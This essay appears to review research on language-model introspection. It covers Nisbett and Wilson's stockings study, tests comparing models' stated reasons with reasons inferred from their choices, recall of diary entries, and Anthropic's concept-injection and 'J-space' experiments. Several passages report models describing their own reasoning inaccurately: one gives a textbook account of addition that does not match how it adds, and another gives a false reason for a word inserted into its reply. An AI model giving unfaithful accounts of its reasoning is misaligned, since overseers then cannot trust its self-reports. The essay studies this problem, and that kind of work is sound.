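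### Accounts that are right for the wrong reason

A correct account would also need checking. Suppose another model did add the ones, carry the one and then add the tens. Asked how it added 36 and 59, it would probably give the same textbook explanation as Claude 3.5 Haiku. The explanation would be true, but it wouldn't show whether the model can observe itself if the model would have given it whatever method it used. More recent models could also describe the two paths correctly without using them, if their training text includes articles about Anthropic's research.

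The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a similar argument about people in 1977. They held that when people explain their own behaviour correctly, they do it by applying common theories about cause and effect, and that an observer with the same theories could do as well. In their best-known experiment, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but said they had chosen it for its quality and denied that its position had any effect.

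Newell and Shanks object that the experimenters asked about the wrong cause. People usually looked at the stockings from left to right. If each person preferred the current pair whenever it seemed no worse than the one before, she would end up with the last. She would have chosen by comparing quality, and position would have mattered only because it determined the order in which she looked. Blaming position would be like saying that someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. Newell and Shanks also cite later research in which people predicted or explained their own responses better than observers did.

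Their first objection doesn't do much to defend Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds, because nothing in the researchers' analysis corresponds to carrying the one. But the later research suggests a way to test models. If a model's account is more accurate than an outsider's guess, or changes when the process inside the model changes, the account must depend on more than textbooks.

### Naming the reason for a choice

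Freedman and Toni published such a comparison in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (June 2026). They tested four models, including two small versions of GPT-5, with and without extended reasoning. For example, a model had to choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and then name the attribute that had mattered most. Other problems concerned public policies and software.

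To infer what had really mattered, the researchers fitted an equation to each model's earlier choices:

logit(p) = β₀ + Σ βₐdₐ

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, dₐ is A's advantage over B on attribute a, and βₐ is the weight the model gives that attribute. The product βₐdₐ is the attribute's contribution to the choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0.8. If A is one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety, and the drugs are otherwise equal, efficacy contributes 1 in favour of A and safety contributes 1.6 in favour of B. Ignoring β₀, the equation predicts that the model will choose B, with safety as the main reason.

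In a separate conversation, the researchers also asked the same model to score how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice.

| Kind of problem | Equation predicted the choice (per cent) | Attribute the model named matched the inferred reason (per cent) | Separate scores matched the inferred reason (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9 | 57.4 | 63.3 |
| Policies | 83.2 | 69.7 | 66.7 |
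| Software | 80.0 | 55.9 | 54.1 |
| All | 80.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |

The models' accounts were clearly related to their choices. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named that attribute as their main reason in at most 0.3 per cent of cases. But chance could explain some of the 61 per cent agreement. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so at most three of the four attributes could favour the option chosen. A model that named one of these at random would match the inferred reason at least a third of the time when the equation had predicted its choice correctly. GPT-5-nano, without extended reasoning, matched it in only 36.8 per cent of the software problems, whereas GPT-5-mini with reasoning reached 85.2 per cent on policies.

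In the separate scores, a model that had just made a choice was no better overall at identifying the reason than the same model in a new conversation where it had made none. This looks like Nisbett and Wilson's result, in which observers do as well as the people they observe. The comparison is not exact, because both answers came from the same model and could reflect the same priorities. A different model would be a better substitute for an outside observer.

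The information criterion raises a further doubt because the equation failed to predict about a fifth of the choices, so it doesn't fully capture how the models decide. Some mismatches may be mistakes in the inferred reason rather than in the model's report. Freedman and Toni accept this and treat the equation as a reconstruction rather than the truth about what happened inside the models.

### Recalling exactly as much as one has learned

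Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested models on recall rather than asking them to describe themselves. They invented thousands of diarists, each with one to eight short diary entries, and trained models on every entry as a separate document. Then they told the models to recall all of one person's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it contained all of that person's entries and nothing else. The models had seen examples of such answers, but not for the diarists in the test.

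Small models recalled what looked like a random number of entries. Larger ones usually recalled the right number if their training data included enough diarists. In the models the researchers examined, accuracy did not fall as the number of entries rose. The Flan-T5 family needed more scale than the others. It did almost perfectly when the researchers put all of a person's entries into a single document, but had much more trouble when the entries were separate.

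Prato and colleagues conclude that sufficiently large models understand how much they know about a topic. But a model can stop at the right point without understanding this. A person who can't say beforehand how many verses a song has can still sing them all and stop after the last one, because no further verse comes to her. To test whether a model knows how much it knows, the researchers could have asked it for the number of entries before it recalled any of them. Their own test shows only that a model can recall what it has learned without adding to it, which is still useful. The largest model they tested had three billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

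### Noticing an inserted concept

Freedman and Toni had to infer what was going on inside their models. Later in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this difficulty by inserting a known concept into a model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he describes finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adding it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he might insert a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something connected with loudness or shouting.

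At the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the inserted concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to notice anything. A true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent could produce that result by luck, but even that rate is far too low to explain the 20 per cent detection rate.

These experiments meet the information criterion better than the others because the researcher knows what the report should mention. Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself, since inserting a concept tends to make a model write about it anyway. The timing is stronger evidence. The report of noticing something appeared before any word connected with the concept, so it couldn't have come from the model reading its own answer.

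Lindsey also made a model's reply begin with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to write it. The model usually said that it was an accident. But if he inserted the concept of bread into the model's internal activity at an earlier point in the conversation, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. Its report therefore depended partly on earlier internal activity, as a genuine report should, although the reason it gave was false.

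Claude Opus 4.1 may have failed four times out of five because it was cautious about saying yes, like some patients with blindsight. If so, it should do better when it has to choose between given answers. Hahami, Jain and Sinha tried this with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025). With Lindsey's procedure, the smaller model also named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, but its performance fell sharply when it had to pick the concept from a list or when they reworded the question about whether anything had been inserted. Yet it could sort insertions into four levels of strength with up to 70 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 25 per cent. It may have detected how much its activity had been disturbed without reliable access to the content. Claude Opus 4.1 may not have the same limitation, but these results show that a 20 per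 cent success rate under one procedure doesn't establish a general ability.

A model that notices an artificial disturbance might still be unable to describe its ordinary processing. Lindsey's experiments give no reason to think it could report the two paths it uses to add numbers.

### Which internal activity a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published research that might explain why models can report only some of their internal activity. According to Dehaene and Naccache (2026) in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the researchers found a part of the activity in a model's middle layers whose contents the model can report. The researchers call this part the "J-space".

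The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache are known for the theory of the global neuronal workspace, which holds that a person becomes conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once, including those for speech, memory and planning. They see several close similarities between this workspace and the J-space. They wrote their commentary after several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, and the Anthropic team changed its report partly in response to their questions, so the commentary is not an entirely independent check.

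The similarity, even if it holds, would concern what Block calls access consciousness, so it would not show that the model experiences anything.

The J-space may also explain why the model misdescribes how it adds 36 and 59. The sum might enter the J-space, where the model can report it, while the two paths that produce it stay outside, much as Logan and Crump's outer loop passes on a word without information about the keystrokes. The model could then give the correct answer, 95, but would have to base its account of the method on what it had learned about arithmetic. Researchers could test this by tracing whether the rough estimate ever enters the J-space, and then putting it there to see whether the model's explanation still mentions carrying the one.
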